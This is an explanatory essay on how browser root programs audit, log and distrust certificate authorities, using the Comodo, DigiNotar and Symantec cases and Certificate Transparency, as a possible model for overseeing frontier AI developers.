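# Browser Root Programs as a Model for Overseeing AI Developers

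## Certificates, certificate authorities and the browsers' lists of trusted ones

Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a given cryptographic key belongs to a given website. A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that checks that whoever requests a certificate controls the website's name, then signs the certificate. The CA's signature is useful only if browsers accept it. The companies that make browsers and operating systems decide which CAs to accept, and they ship their software with a list of the CAs it accepts by default, called the root store. A company's root program is the team and written policy it uses to decide which CAs enter, stay in or leave its root store.

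Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, run the four root programs that cover most of the web, though no legislature gave them this role. Since 2011 they have made CAs undergo audits, explain their failures in public and enter their certificates in public logs. They have also removed several CAs that fell short from their lists of trusted CAs.

### What happens when a browser opens a secure page

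Encryption on the web relies on pairs of keys. A website gives out one, the public key, and keeps the other secret, and nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one. The weak point is the delivery of the public key, because somebody who controls the network between a customer and a bank can send the customer's browser a different key and pose as the bank. The browser cannot tell from the key alone who it belongs to.

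To get a certificate, a website's operator applies to a certificate authority (CA). The CA checks at least that the applicant controls the domain name, which it can do by sending a test message to that domain. For more elaborate types of certificate, it also checks the organisation behind the site. Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava point out in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (2024) that a thief who has hijacked a domain name can pass the basic check, because it tests only for control.

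When a browser connects, the site sends its certificate, and the browser checks the name, the expiry date and the signature. The browser must also check whether to trust the signer. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) describes the usual chain, in which the CA signs the site's certificate with an intermediate key and signs that key's certificate with its root key. CAs keep the root key offline in a guarded room and use intermediate keys for daily work. The root certificate is signed only with its own key, so the browser looks it up in the root store to decide whether to trust it. The page opens if the root is there, but if no chain leads to a trusted root, the browser shows a full-page warning.

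Few site owners can tolerate that warning, and the vendor controls when it appears. On 3 December 2026 Google announced in a blog post of a few paragraphs, *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting CAs that sign with a common type of key known as P-256. The change is part of a move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. By Hurst's count, about one in four unexpired certificates were issued under such CAs. Most site owners will notice nothing, because their next routine renewal will bring a replacement, but the CAs have a little over three months to issue all those replacements under different keys.

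### Why one bad authority endangers every site

Any CA in the root store can sign a certificate for any name, and the browser will accept it. A bank that buys its certificate from the most careful CA is therefore still exposed to the carelessness of the others. Ma, Durumeric, Bailey and colleagues, who surveyed root stores in 2021, observed that whoever compromises a single trusted root can impersonate nearly every site on the web.

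In March 2011, intruders obtained the password of a partner firm of Comodo, then one of the three largest CAs, and used the firm's account to issue nine certificates for domains belonging to Google, Yahoo, Skype and Mozilla. The attack did not depend on any of these companies being a Comodo customer. Comodo revoked the certificates (cancelled them before they expired) when it discovered them, but a CA cannot revoke a certificate it doesn't know about.

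Users can do little to protect themselves. They can remove a root from the list manually, but CAs also sign for one another, so the same issuer's certificates may still lead back to another trusted root. Users can't safely rely on CAs to be careful either. Serrano, Hadan and Camp examined more than 1,300 instances of CA behaviour and found several firms whose business model put selling certificates ahead of following the rules for issuing them. Some had backdated certificates. Issuing a certificate in breach of the rules is called misissuance, whether or not anyone is harmed.

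### What each party wants

CAs want customers, and customers want certificates quickly and easily. Grindal and colleagues cite an estimate of 160 million dollars for the certificate market in 2023, which is tiny compared with the revenues of the companies that run the largest root programs. The biggest issuer, Let's Encrypt, is a nonprofit that provides certificates for free; it issued 61 per cent of the certificates in their January 2023 sample of nearly half a million web addresses. A commercial CA outside the root stores has almost nothing to sell, so a place in them raises the price when somebody buys the company.

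Browser vendors earn money, mostly indirectly, from people using the web, so they want people to feel safe there. They would like CAs to check applicants thoroughly and renew certificates often. But they also want pages to load, because a browser that blocks too many sites loses users to a laxer one. This gives vendors a reason to act together, since users can't avoid a warning by switching browsers if every browser shows it.

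Site owners want cheap, reliable certificates that they don't have to replace at short notice. Users want their passwords and card numbers kept private, and most have never heard of a CA. Both groups are too large and scattered to organise, and neither has a vote on the rules. In practice, CAs represent the site owners who are their customers, and browser vendors represent users.

How well the vendors do so is debatable. Hurst, a security engineer who writes often about CAs, judges them favorably in *The WebPKI's Moral Hazard Problem*. He argues that a browser that fails at security loses users, whereas a CA can push most of the harm from its mistakes onto strangers and therefore lobbies for leniency. He probably judges the browsers a little too favorably, because hardly any user could tell that a browser had accepted a false certificate, and leaving Apple's or Google's phones over it would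 be expensive. The Comodo attack showed that the vendors had a more direct motive, since two of the four companies whose names the intruders forged, Google and Mozilla, make browsers.

Grindal and colleagues overstate the case when they add that the vendors have no stake in the market for certificates and so gain nothing from shutting out a CA unfairly. Google has its own CA, Google Trust Services, which the same paper lists as a supplier to the network company Cloudflare. Google therefore judges CAs that compete with its own, although the sums involved are trivial for it.

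The vendors have leverage because there are so few of them. Systems from Apple, Google and Microsoft accounted for about 90% of browser use on both phones and desktops in 2023. Most other software that needs a root store copies one. Ma, Durumeric and Bailey traced nearly everything they examined back to Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla. Google started its own program in 2022, but Apple's policies prevent Chrome on iPhones from using Google's list, according to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

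### The tools of a root program

Hurst estimates that each of these programs typically has one or two people overseeing some 60 organisations, which together issue more than 450,000 certificates an hour. Nobody could inspect that output by hand, so the programs' rules leave most of the checking to the CAs, their auditors and any outsider who cares to look. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) is a good example of such rules.

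To be admitted to Google's list, a CA must have passed at least one complete audit and generated its root key within the past five years. It must use that root only for website certificates, and it must be able to automatically issue and renew every type of certificate it offers. Google removes roots whose keys are more than 15 years old, on a schedule that began in April 2026, and from September 2027 it will allow each CA owner only two roots. A CA must tell Google about a sale at least 30 days in advance, where the law permits, and Google may require the new owner to apply again.

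A CA must undergo a full audit at least once a year for as long as its root stays in the store, with no gaps between the periods covered. Auditors use published criteria to check whether the CA follows its own written commitments and the industry's common rules. Google can order extra audits, for instance to confirm that a CA has fixed a fault.

A CA that breaks any part of the policy, however minor it considers the breach, must publish an incident report on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. The report must explain the failure, its cause and its repair. If the CA misses a deadline for revoking certificates, it must publish a second report about the delay. Google bases its judgement on what the CA has disclosed publicly, and considers how candid and prompt the reports are as well as the fault itself.

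Public logs provide a check that does not depend on the CA's honesty. Under Certificate Transparency (CT), CAs submit certificates to append-only logs that anyone can search, so the owner of a domain name can spot a certificate they did not authorize. For each submission, the log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which commits the log to publishing the entry. Under Google's *Certificate Transparency* policy, a certificate without enough SCTs fails to validate in Chrome.

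A root program's ultimate sanction is distrust, a decision to stop accepting some or all of an authority's certificates. A vendor can delete a root at once, which breaks every site that relies on it. Google usually sets a cutoff date instead. Chrome keeps accepting certificates timestamped before that date until they expire, but rejects newer ones. This gives site owners time to move to another CA, while the old one can no longer sell new certificates that Chrome accepts. Google chose this method for the remaining root of the Indian company eMudhra in late 2026, as it announced in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*. Google makes such decisions at its "sole discretion", though it commits to considering the context of each incident first.

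### The CA/Browser Forum and its votes

Google's policy also obliges CAs to follow the Baseline Requirements, the minimum rules for issuing and revoking website certificates. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body in which CAs and browser vendors vote, sets these rules. The forum began in 2005, when Comodo called a meeting in New York. One participant told Grindal and colleagues that the idea was to "come up with a plan to kill DV Certs", the cheap certificates that verify only control of a domain and were reducing the established CAs' profits. The meetings continued after that plan failed.

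The voting rule lets either CAs or browser vendors block a proposal. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws*, a proposal passes if it wins at least two thirds of the votes cast by CAs and at least half plus one of the votes cast by browser vendors. Each organisation has one vote, abstentions do not count, and more than half of the active members must take part. In 2023 the Forum had 55 voting CAs and 11 voting browser vendors. If all of them had voted, 19 CAs could have blocked a proposal that every browser vendor supported.

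CAs and browsers have rarely clashed outright. Of the 192 ballots that Grindal and colleagues counted from 2013 on, 156 passed, most with almost no opposition. In only four did the CAs vote down something the browsers wanted. These figures may overstate how much the two groups agree, since members have little reason to force a vote they expect to lose.

The CAs' veto also has limited force, because browser vendors can demand more than the Forum has agreed. Google, for example, states that its policy goes beyond the Baseline Requirements in places. Only browser vendors can remove a CA from their root stores, and the Forum disclaims any regulatory power over its members. A CA that votes against a stricter rule in the Forum may therefore still have to follow it to stay in Chrome.

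### Why private firms came to run the system

According to Mueller's *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* (2026), most people who thought about certificate authorities (CAs) in the early 1990s expected governments to be in charge of them. The technical format for certificates, X.509, came from the International Telecommunication Union, a treaty organisation, and its designers had pictured national telephone monopolies at the top of the hierarchy. A 1994 proposal called for a single national root in the United States, which would deal with other countries' roots directly or through a United Nations agency. In March 1995 Utah passed a law that made a state agency the root authority and had it license private CAs. Washington, Florida, California and Malaysia later passed laws on the same pattern.

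Commerce and distrust of the state overtook these plans. Netscape, then the leading browser company, wanted people to shop online, and in September 1995 it released a version of its browser with a set of CAs built in. VeriSign, founded that April to sell certificates, found that it didn't need a licensing law because it could allocate risks through click-through contracts. By the end of 2000 it had sold more than 485,000 website certificates. Meanwhile, the Clinton administration had been pressing since 1993 for the power to hold copies of users' secret keys, and in 1996 a White House draft tied the regulation of CAs to that plan. The backlash against government access to keys left officials with a much smaller role.

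The root store began as a list that one company put into its product to make online shopping work, and the power to regulate came with it more or less by accident. That power now extends to countries that would not have agreed to it by treaty. In late 2025, Mueller sampled websites under China's .cn domain and found that foreign CAs, especially American ones, had issued a dominant share of their certificates.

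Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava explain in economic terms why the arrangement lasted. They treat reliable authentication as a public good, meaning that one person's use doesn't leave less for others and there is little reason to exclude anyone. In textbook theory, private firms undersupply such goods, but a handful of large firms had strong reasons to pay for this one because a bad CA hurts every browser and each browser gains when people trust the web. For a CA, being trusted is a private good, and CAs can be punished because each can lose that status individually. Governments, they argue, were badly placed to do the same work because their authority stops at the border and some of them are among the attackers. Kazakhstan, for example, pressed its citizens to install a root that would have let the state read their traffic.

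The argument is convincing about why the vendors could act but weaker about when they did. One person interviewed for the paper said that certificates were issued under no rules at all from 1995 to 2005, although browsers had root stores throughout. The results since then look impressive. A 2018 study that the paper cites found faults in more than 12 per cent of the certificates issued in 2012 and in only 0.02 per cent of those from 2017. Some of that improvement must come from automation, though, because three big issuers with almost no errors had signed 80 per cent of the certificates in the study.

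Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also depend on other private firms for computing power and access to users. Could those firms require developers to accept audits and report their failures publicly, and remove those that fall short, as browser vendors have done with CAs?

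## DigiNotar, 2011: a breached authority and the first common rules

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch CA, and forged at least 531 certificates. For weeks, somebody used one of them to intercept the Gmail traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar had known about the break-in since July but had not disclosed it. When the forgery became public at the end of August, browser vendors stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and the company was bankrupt about three weeks later.

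The attack on Comodo that March had given other CAs three months' warning. The same person may have carried out both attacks. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, reported that a script on a DigiNotar server contained a phrase also found in the Comodo attack, roughly "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader". Prins ran Fox-IT, the Dutch security company that investigated the break-in. Its final report, *Black Tulip* (2012), by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, gives the fullest account.

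### How the intruder got certificates signed

DigiNotar's physical security was much stronger than its network security. To enter the room that held the main CA servers, staff had to pass through several locked doors, then use a hand scan and a PIN. On 17 June the intruder got into the company's public web servers, which ran outdated software, and moved from there to the office network. The CA servers had no direct connection to the internet, but by 1 July the intruder had reached them by tunnelling through machines they already controlled. All the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them. According to Prins, the password was weak, and the servers his team examined had no antivirus software.

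The signing keys were in a separate hardware device, and an employee had to activate each key with a smartcard and a PIN. This protected the keys against theft, but the intruder didn't need to steal them, because the CA software signed requests automatically while a key was active. DigiNotar could not produce records of when its staff had activated most of the keys. The intruder began trying to forge certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July.

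The forged certificates bore the names of Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft's update service, the CIA, Mossad and several certificate authorities. Twenty-six were for \*.google.com, which covers Gmail and Google's other services.

### Six weeks of silence

DigiNotar had an automated daily test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. The test had stopped working, and when staff restored it on 19 July, it immediately showed a mismatch. DigiNotar revoked 128 forged certificates that day, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July. It also called in the outside security firm that already did its regular penetration tests and audits. That firm reported two days later that the intruder had taken over two of the CA servers. Fox-IT later found that the intruder had taken over all eight.

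By the end of July DigiNotar thought it had contained the intrusion, although it had already found that somebody in Iran was checking whether a forged certificate was still valid. It had revoked 332 certificates but had not revoked about 200 of the forged certificates that Fox-IT eventually counted, including one for \*.google.com that did not appear in the CA system's records.

Large-scale use of that certificate began on 4 August. The attackers probably planted false entries in the servers that translate website names into network addresses, which sent people trying to reach Google to a machine the attackers controlled. Most browsers accepted the certificate because a trusted CA had issued it, and opened the page. The attackers could then read a victim's mail and capture the password or login cookie. With access to the mailbox, they could also reset the victim's passwords for other services.

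DigiNotar could not use revocation to stop the fraudulent certificates it had no record of issuing. Browsers can check with a CA's server whether a certificate is still valid, but DigiNotar's server returned "good" for any serial number that was not on its list of revoked certificates. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to reject every serial number it did not recognise.

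In the log of these queries, Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 network addresses that had checked the forged Google certificate, 95 per cent of them in Iran. Most of the others they sampled belonged to services that people use to hide their location. The count only roughly indicates the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some older browsers never sent such queries.

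On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user wrote on Google's support forum that Chrome had blocked the page. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own sites, which the forged certificate failed. The forgery was therefore discovered because the attackers had chosen a target that also made a browser. If they had impersonated a bank, Chrome would have had no such check. The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, 41 days after it had discovered the first forgeries.

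### The browsers remove DigiNotar

Google, Mozilla and Microsoft published warnings on 29 August. Five days later the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most of the browser makers that still trusted it did the same. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on 19 September. Its American parent company, Vasco, had claimed that the breach would have little material impact on the business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

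Removal was harder for the Dutch state, which used DigiNotar's certificates for services such as vehicle and property registration. Arnbak and van Eijk (2012), in *Certificate Authority Collapse*, describe how the interior minister announced on television at one in the morning that the government was taking over DigiNotar's operations, although no law gave it that power. DigiNotar was a small CA, but the government was a large enough customer to get Microsoft, whose software was common in Dutch public offices, to delay removing DigiNotar while those offices changed suppliers. *The DigiNotar Case*, an article from the British technology-law society SCL, points out that this delay allowed possibly compromised dealings between citizens and the state to continue.

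Comodo had kept its place in the root stores after its own breach, and two differences plausibly explain why DigiNotar did not. First, Comodo was larger. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calculated that a single Comodo certificate had directly signed 85,440 others, so removing it would have cut off tens of thousands of websites. Second, Comodo could list the nine certificates it had to cancel, whereas DigiNotar could not produce a complete list, because its logs were on the servers the intruder controlled and somebody had tampered with them. A forged certificate could also match a genuine one in everything except its key. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers, and that software makers had to remove the CAs concerned. That justified removing DigiNotar whatever its size, but the comparison does not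 show whether the vendors would have removed a CA as large as Comodo in the same circumstances.

### Why the market had not prevented it

At the time, researchers saw DigiNotar as one case of a wider market failure. Because any CA can sign for any site, customers have little reason to pay for better security.

Customers could not easily tell good security from bad either. Arnbak and van Eijk give the example of VeriSign, whose corporate network was breached in 2010. The public found out only in February 2012, when Reuters noticed a disclosure required by new American securities rules. VeriSign's former technology chief said he first heard of the breach from Reuters. The company maintained that there was no sign the attack had touched its certificate systems, but outsiders had no way to check. Another CA, Trustwave, had let third parties issue certificates for any site so that they could monitor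 employees' traffic, and claimed this was common practice among CAs.

Users bore most of the harm when a CA failed. CAs commonly disclaimed liability for losses that people suffered by relying on their certificates. Almost nobody would read these terms before using a website, because that meant inspecting the certificate, visiting the CA's website and finding the right contract among what could be dozens of documents.

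Arnbak later developed the diagnosis with other co-authors, and Grindal and colleagues reply to that version. They argue that collective action by browser vendors, CAs and nonprofits has since greatly reduced, if not eliminated, each of these problems without government intervention. They point to common rules, public logs of certificates (a response to DigiNotar), shorter certificate lifetimes, automation and the removal of a large CA that broke the rules.

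Their reply is strongest on hidden quality, because outsiders can now inspect much of what a CA issues. It is weaker on the danger from a single bad CA. Root stores have shrunk (Microsoft's fell from more than 300 root certificates in 2016 to fewer than 250 in 2023), but any CA still in them can sign certificates for any site. The harm to users has probably changed least, since removing a CA punishes it but does not compensate the people whose mail was read. Governments also did more than the argument suggests. A securities rule brought the VeriSign breach to light, and the Dutch state published Fox-IT's findings on DigiNotar within a week of the investigation starting.

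### The Baseline Requirements

The CA/Browser Forum had agreed on detailed rules in 2007, but only for "extended validation" certificates, the most elaborate type. In April 2011, a month after the Comodo attack, it published a draft of the Baseline Requirements for public comment. It finished them that November, and they took effect on 1 July 2012.

Work on the common rules was under way before anybody broke into DigiNotar, but the scandal probably made it harder for CAs to delay or weaken them. The Forum became more formal afterwards, adopting written bylaws in November 2012. Grindal and colleagues describe the modern Forum as a product of the DigiNotar incident, which is a broader claim than the dates support.

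The first version set out how a CA must check applicants' identities, what a certificate must contain, which cryptographic methods are acceptable and when a CA must revoke a certificate. It also covered security, audits, liability and the delegation of work to other firms. Browser vendors and the more technically advanced CAs pushed for the rules, and the other CAs accepted the extra cost because they needed to stay in the root stores.

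Much of the text concerns the certificates themselves. *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, the 2018 study whose error rates Grindal and colleagues cite, counted 83 clauses in a later version on certificates' fields and extensions, 20 on the management of a CA, and 11 on revocation. A rule about a certificate's format is easy to write precisely, and anyone with a copy of the certificate can check whether it was followed. Weak passwords and unpatched servers, which let the intruder into DigiNotar, are visible only from inside the company.

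One of the revocation rules forbids a CA's server to return "good" for a certificate the CA never issued, a fault that had helped the attackers in Iran. In September 2017 the researchers tested this by sending a made-up serial number to the 1,419 such servers they had found, and 25 still returned "good".

### What an audit covers

Outsiders cannot see a CA's passwords and servers, so the root programs rely on auditors to check them. The auditors use two main sets of criteria. American and Canadian accountancy bodies developed one, called WebTrust. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body with many industry members, writes the other, which many European CAs use.

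In a WebTrust audit, the CA's managers sign a statement that the company disclosed its practices, followed them and met the criteria during a given period. The auditor tests the statement by interviewing staff and examining records, systems and a sample of certificates, then gives an opinion on whether it is fair. An ETSI auditor compares the CA's operations with the published standard and certifies that they conform. Neither auditor inspects every certificate or watches the CA all year.

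The CA chooses and pays its auditor. Browser vendors depend on the audit but are not the auditor's customers. An auditor who fails many clients may struggle to find new ones. The same conflict of interest arises in proposals for private auditors of AI developers.

Private auditing and public oversight both failed at DigiNotar. According to Arnbak and van Eijk, the company had passed several periodic audits against ETSI standards, both for its extended validation certificates and for those it issued for legally binding electronic signatures. Dutch law imposed stricter security and audit duties on the signature certificates, and the national telecoms regulator supervised them, but the intruder took over the server that issued them too. A Dutch government review, *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, found that the criteria for supervision had been unclear.

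It is hard to tell whether the auditors did their work badly or the standards had the wrong requirements. DigiNotar guarded its server room well but its network badly, which suggests that the standards were at least part of the problem, since a locked door is easier to verify than the day-to-day security of a network.

Critics often say that a clean CA audit shows only that the CA met a minimum standard. Evidence from after the Baseline Requirements supports them. The 2018 study found that nine of the 63 owners of Mozilla-trusted CAs had broken the rules in more than 90 per cent of their certificates. Mozilla required regular audits, but these had not prevented such widespread faults. Most of the nine were small, and small CAs like these typically repeated the same few errors, which software could find in seconds.

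### Did the rules reduce errors?

*Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* introduced such a program, now known as ZLint, with 224 tests based on the written rules. The program was run on 240 million certificates from public logs and internet scans. The paper counted a certificate as misissued if it broke a rule containing the word "must", either in the Baseline Requirements or in the technical standard for certificates.

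| Year of issue | Certificates | Misissued | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2012 | 2,321,127 | 287,454 | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 2,875,293 | 240,943 | 8.4% |
| 2014 | 3,557,671 | 101,631 | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 7,037,597 | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50,420,144 | 24,008 | 0.04% |
| 2017 (January to July) | 102,187,984 | 23,207 | 0.02% |

The best evidence that the rules worked comes from the years up to 2015. The number of faulty certificates fell by almost 90 per cent while the total number of certificates tripled, so the improvement cannot be due only to new, careful issuers diluting the old ones. The record of GoDaddy, a large American CA, also fits the view that the rules helped. More than 38,000 of its certificates still valid in 2017 lacked a required field. GoDaddy had issued all of them in late 2012 and early 2013, soon after the Baseline Requirements took effect, and did not repeat the mistake.

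The later fall in the share of faulty certificates is due much more to Let's Encrypt, a free, automated CA launched in 2016. Only 13 of its 36 million valid certificates were faulty. Without it, the share for 2017 would be 0.2 per cent, ten times the headline figure but still far below the 2013 level. The number of faulty certificates had also stopped falling. At the pace of its first seven months, 2017 would have ended with about 40,000, more than either of the two previous years.

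The rules most likely caused a good part of the early improvement, because they specified exactly what CAs had to fix and gave browsers a standard to enforce. The improvement alone does not prove this, because every CA that browsers trusted came under the rules at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group. CAs were also replacing old software and facing more scrutiny after DigiNotar.

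The figures are weaker evidence of protection from another DigiNotar. Most errors that ZLint finds are formatting faults, such as a missing field, and many do no direct harm. If the intruder at DigiNotar had copied the format of a genuine certificate, ZLint would have passed the forgery. The study did find that frequent errors are a reasonable sign of a badly run CA, so the count is useful as a warning. But an average over 100 million certificates mostly reflects the biggest issuers, and an attacker needs only one weak CA, which may be a small one like DigiNotar.

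## Symantec, 2015–2018: public certificate logs and the removal of a market leader

After the DigiNotar breach, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, all then at Google, designed Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public certificate logs. In September 2015, Google learned from the logs of a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. The issuer was Symantec, an American security company and one of the largest CAs. Google and others then found so many more faults that the browser vendors agreed to stop trusting almost everything Symantec's certificate systems had issued. They finished doing so in late 2018, after Symantec had sold the business for about $950 million and a stake in the buyer.

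### How a certificate gets into a log

A CA that wants a certificate to work in Chrome usually starts by preparing a pre-certificate, a copy of the certificate with an added marker that makes browsers reject it. The CA sends this copy to several logs. Google, DigiCert (itself a CA) and other firms run these logs. Each log checks that the copy comes from a CA it accepts and returns an SCT, a signed and dated promise to publish the entry, usually within a day. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website. The CA uses a pre-certificate because it needs the SCTs before it can finish the certificate that contains them.

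When a browser receives the certificate, it checks the logs' signatures on the SCTs. This check matters most when a CA is dishonest or an intruder controls it. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I* explains that a careless CA would log its mistakes along with its other certificates, but a CA that meant to deceive would leave the false certificate out of the logs. If browsers reject unlogged certificates, the attacker gains nothing by hiding one.

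An SCT is only a promise, so a log's operator could still fail to publish the entry or delete it later. Logs therefore store their entries in a hash tree (also called a Merkle tree), which lets outsiders check for both kinds of cheating without downloading the whole log.

### A worked example with eight certificates

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes in CT. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct two pieces of data that share a hash.

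Suppose a log holds eight certificates. The log hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It then hashes neighbouring results in pairs, so h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, and repeats this until one hash is left. The log signs and publishes this last hash, called the root hash, which is unrelated to a CA's root certificate.

```
                  top hash
               /            \
          h1234              h5678
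         /     \            /     \
      h12      h34       h56      h78
     /  \     /  \      /  \     /  \
   h1   h2  h3   h4   h5   h6  h7   h8
```

To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. Anyone who has the certificate can do the rest:

1. Hash the certificate to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Hash h12 with h34 to get h1234.
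4. Hash h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the signed top hash.

If the two match, the certificate was in the tree when the operator signed the top hash, because nobody could have found a different certificate that leads to the same result. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof, and they let someone check the certificate without seeing the other seven.

An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of certificates adds only one level, so the proof for a log of *n* certificates has about log₂ *n* hashes.

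| Certificates in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| about 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| about 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

Educated Guesswork uses Let's Encrypt to show how much data this saves. Let's Encrypt had about 300 million valid certificates when the post appeared, and a full copy would have taken up roughly 300 gigabytes, far too much to send to every phone. Proving that one certificate was among the 3 million it issued on a given day would have taken about 22 hashes, which together are smaller than a typical web page's icon.

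### Checking that nothing has disappeared

The tree also allows a consistency proof, which shows that a log has only added entries. Suppose the log held six certificates yesterday and holds eight today. Yesterday's top hash was the hash of h1234 and h56. Today h56 and h78 combine into h5678, and the top hash is the hash of h1234 and h5678.

The operator supplies h1234, h56 and h78. Someone who kept yesterday's top hash first checks that combining h1234 with h56 reproduces it. They then combine h56 with h78, combine h1234 with the result, and check that this gives today's top hash. Both checks succeed only if the first six certificates are still there, unchanged and in the same order, because deleting or altering one would change h1234 or h56. Consistency proofs also grow by only about one hash when a log doubles in size.

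A dishonest operator could keep two trees, one with the false certificate to show to the victim and one without it to show to the website's owner. Each tree would pass both tests on its own. But the operator has to sign both top hashes, and anyone who obtains two different signed hashes for the same point in the log's history can prove the fraud. This protection works only if people compare the hashes they receive. Browsers rarely request proofs when they open a page. They rely on the signatures in the SCTs, and Chrome requires SCTs from more than one log, so a single dishonest operator isn't enough to deceive it.

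### Who reads the logs, and what they cannot do

Anyone can monitor a log by downloading its new entries and searching them for particular names. Large companies look for their own domains, and smaller ones can pay a monitoring service to do it. Researchers and browser vendors search for certificates that break the rules, whoever owns the domain. Similar public logs could record other signed things, such as software or AI models.

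Logs expose misissuance after the fact but do not prevent it. A log cannot verify who owns a domain, so it accepts false certificates from a recognised CA along with genuine ones. It also cannot revoke a certificate, so an attacker can use a false one until somebody notices it, the CA revokes it and browsers receive the revocation. Educated Guesswork adds that detection is uneven, because the operators of a big, well-run site may know every certificate they have requested, but those of a small site often don't, and outsiders can't easily tell which of its certificates are false.

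The logs also help protect small sites, because once somebody finds one suspicious certificate, anyone can search the rest of that CA's output for similar ones. In Symantec's case, the first was for google.com, and most of those found later were for obscure domain names.

### The google.com certificate

Symantec got most of its certificate business in 2010 by buying VeriSign's security division for $1.28 billion, according to Fortune (2017). The purchase included some of the oldest and most widely accepted roots on the web. It sold certificates under the names VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL as well as its own.

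On 14 September 2015 Thawte issued an extended validation pre-certificate for google.com and www.google.com. Google found it in its own and DigiCert's logs, and published a warning four days later. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, explained that it came from an internal test at Symantec, was valid for one day and had probably put no users at risk. The discovery depended partly on luck, because Chrome had required logging since January only for extended validation certificates. If Symantec's testers had chosen an ordinary certificate, it might never have appeared in a log.

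After an investigation, Symantec reported that it had issued 23 test certificates, covering five organisations, without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, along with 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

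Most of these certificates were nearly harmless, because a domain that doesn't exist has no visitors to deceive. The Baseline Requirements had allowed certificates for unregistered names until April 2014. Google was more worried that a leading CA had been told of a problem, had audited itself and still could not say how large the problem was. Symantec lacked DigiNotar's excuse, which was that an intruder had tampered with the records it needed to list its forged certificates.

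Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of the company's failures, dates the practice back to 2009. Symantec checked the list for accuracy. Some testers could use old software tools to obtain certificates without review, and reviewers sometimes approved colleagues' requests without properly checking them. Symantec dismissed three employees.

Google kept Symantec's certificates trusted in Chrome for the time being, but required the company to log all the certificates it issued from 1 June 2016 and warned that Chrome might otherwise show errors for them. It also asked Symantec to explain publicly why it had missed the extra certificates, and to undergo an outside audit that would check, among other things, whether employees could have obtained the secret keys of the test certificates. The logging requirement was easy for Symantec to meet, but it would let outsiders see nearly every certificate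 the company issued from then on.

### Outside firms that could issue certificates

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, posted a list of about 270 suspicious certificates he had found in the logs. They came from several CAs and contained words such as "test" or "example". Symantec traced 127 of them to its own systems and found that one of its partners, the Korean company CrossCert, had issued all 127.

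CrossCert was one of four outside firms that checked applicants for Symantec, along with Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur. All four could also get certificates issued without approval from anyone at Symantec, and browsers could not distinguish these certificates from Symantec's own.

Symantec gave its version of events in *Issue T*, a statement to Mozilla's public mailing list. Its software had flagged the test certificates as suspicious, but CrossCert's managers had authorised staff to override the warnings. Overrides were routine because the software also flagged many legitimate requests, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides. Symantec withdrew CrossCert's access on the day of Ayer's post, and the next day it revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid.

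The audits had missed all this. The Korean branch of the accountancy firm Ernst & Young had given CrossCert a clean report for the year from July 2015 to June 2016. That year included none of the 127 certificates, which CrossCert had issued before June 2012 or after June 2016. The timing was bad luck, but Symantec also discovered that CrossCert had cut the scope of the audit to save money, so the auditor had not sampled from every CA under which CrossCert could issue certificates. The auditor had not disclosed this limit in its report.

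The other partners were not obviously better. Mozilla found that Certsuperior's audit described poorly trained staff, an insecure network and untrusted employees with access to the issuing system. The firm's auditor was not licensed for the work before 2016. Certisur had never been audited against the Baseline Requirements. Symantec said it had supervised its partners mainly through their audits, but it noticed few of these gaps until 2016 or later.

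The root programs had also been slow. Symantec's own audits for 2015 listed several breaches, including unauthorised employees who could issue certificates and a failure to review system logs. Mozilla received those audits and raised no objection at the time. It later conceded that its failure to object made it unreasonable to punish Symantec for those breaches alone.

### 127 certificates or 30,000?

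Google published its response on 23 March 2017, claiming that an initial 127 certificates had "expanded to include at least 30,000", issued over several years. Symantec called that figure untrue and maintained that the correct number was 127.

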